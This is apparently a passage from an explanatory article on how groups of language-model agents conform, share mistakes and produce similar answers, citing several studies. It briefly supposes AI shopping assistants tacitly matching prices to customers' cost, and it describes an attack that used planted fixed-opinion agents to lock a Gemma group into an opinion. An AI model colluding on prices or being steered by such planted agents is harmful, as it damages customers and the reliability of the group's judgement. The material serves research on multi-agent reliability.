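| 20% | 17% | 31% |
| 10% | 8% | 17% |
| 6% | 6% | 13% |

Support for A grows when the chance of choosing it is higher than its current share. With the strong preference this is true in every row, so the group ends up supporting A wherever it starts. With the weak preference the tipping point is about 28%, so a group that starts at 40% also moves to A, but one that starts at 20% falls to about 6% and stays there. The agents in that group still have the same weak preference, and each would probably choose A if the group were evenly split, but they follow the 94% who support B. Chance could eventually move a small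 group out of this state, so De Marzo and colleagues describe such states as long-lived, not permanent.

A trap can exist only if β is greater than 1 and the preference, ignoring its sign, is weaker than:

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh(√(1 − 1/β))

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27, which lies between the two preferences in the table.

The result depends on the model and the question because together they determine β and h. Groups running on Google's Gemma 3 27B settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" if they started evenly split. If 90% started with "biological sex classification", nearly all the groups stayed trapped in that opinion. But Gemma groups always came back to renewable energy over fossil fuels, and groups running on Llama 3.1 8B were never trapped on the gender question. According to the formula, Gemma groups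 could get trapped on more than 60% of the questions, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini groups.

An attacker could use such a trap. The researchers added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50 Gemma agents, then removed them, and the group kept supporting it. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 agents with a fixed opinion had no lasting effect.

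This study uses "aligned" in a narrow sense. A group counts as misaligned if it holds the opposite opinion to the one it would reach if its agents started out evenly split, and nobody checked whether any person wants that default opinion. The definition applies even to matters of taste, such as whether the agents support cats or dogs. If a model's default were harmful, a group that somebody had talked out of it would also count as misaligned.

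The experiment probably makes conformity look stronger than it would be in real work, because the agents saw a list of opinions without reasons. The researchers also turned off or minimised the models' reasoning where they could. However, evidence doesn't always protect a group, since the teams that diluted their expert's advice about the Moon had seen good reasons to follow it.

### When models make the same mistakes

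Agents that ignored each other would avoid this trap, but they could still all make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and a majority vote decides. If their mistakes are independent, the vote is right 89.6% of the time. If their mistakes are always the same, it is right 80% of the time, no better than a single model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection and 42% in the other. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies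 and had different designs. If that pattern continues, better models will be less useful for catching each other's mistakes.

In an October 2026 test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

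Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer would attract people too. That makes random guessing a weak baseline. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter one that accounts for each model's habits in choosing wrong answers. It still found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident mistakes, but the sample was only 46 questions, and not all comparisons were statistically significant.

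How consistent two models appear also depends on the measure. Suppose each model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, but they have only two of those questions in common and give the same wrong answer to both. On Kim and colleagues' measure, they agree 100% of the time when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides the number of shared wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong, which gives 2 out of 18, or 11%. The second figure is more useful to a developer who wants one model to catch another's mistakes.

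Shared mistakes also distort the grades given by AI judges, which many studies rely on. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

In a simulation of hiring, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of them may have been rightly excluded, since 20 careful recruiters would also agree that some people were unsuitable. But if the models misjudge an applicant, every firm may reject that person.

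### Is there an "Artificial Hivemind"?

Models can also give similar responses when there is no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. It converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Responses from the same model were usually even more similar. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

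*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the problem. The original study compared them with responses to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.1. But two responses to the same request share a topic and a style even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas, such as a metaphor about a river and one about a thief, typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceed 0.8, compared with about 61% of the pairs in the original study. So some extra similarity remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested. The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the unrelated responses as only a reference for the scale.

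The reanalysis confirms that models usually compare time to a river, which appeared in 80.5% of the 750 time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from newer models. The rest were spread over many ideas, and the weaver wasn't a second main group. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a usable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Without such a sample, it is hard to say whether models are less varied than people or just as unoriginal.

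Asking for something unusual helped a little. With the best prompts, the most common idea's share of the responses that a model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

### Which kinds of consistency are worth having?

Ballestero and colleagues tested when similarity helps and when it hurts. They asked pairs of players to name something, such as a city, and rewarded some pairs for giving the same answer and others for giving different ones. The table shows how often the two answers matched when each language model played a copy of itself and when people played each other.

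| Reward | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| For matching | 72% | 31% |
| For differing | 27% | 3.5% |

The models matched each other's choices far more easily than people did, but when they needed to choose differently, they clashed far more often. Their written reasoning often included the idea of picking something obscure, but copies of one model tend to produce the same obscure answer. Picking at random would have largely solved the problem, since two players who each choose one of 26 letters at random will differ 96% of the time. The models did better when told to write a long list and then pick from it at random. Pairing different models also reduced clashes, but it made matching harder.

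Whether a developer should want agents to agree depends on what they are agreeing about. Delivery robots should all keep to the same side of the corridor, and it hardly matters which. Agents looking for security flaws should search in different places. AI assistants for two competing shops may find it easy to match prices, but the shops' customers would be better off if they didn't.

The case for the first demand is stronger, because if a model's standard changes with its role or partner, we learn little about its other roles by testing it in one. Consistency is valuable only if the standard is good, since a model can be consistently dishonest.

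The third demand is harder to defend as it stands. People hold meetings partly to change each other's minds, and a group of agents that always kept to its members' first answers would gain nothing from discussion. It makes more sense to compare the group with a written standard than with its members' defaults. A departure from those defaults is still a useful warning, because tests of single agents won't have covered the group's new behavior.

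Agents can share a standard and still judge independently. Several reviewers could apply the same rules while running on different models, and each could answer before seeing the others' answers. This would reduce conformity because reviewers couldn't follow a majority they hadn't seen, but they might still share mistakes from their training.

Variety is also of limited use if nobody can tell which answer is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models' vote often failed to select the right answer. A developer who asks 15 models for a program can run every version and keep one that works, but choosing among 15 answers to a legal question still requires someone who knows the law.
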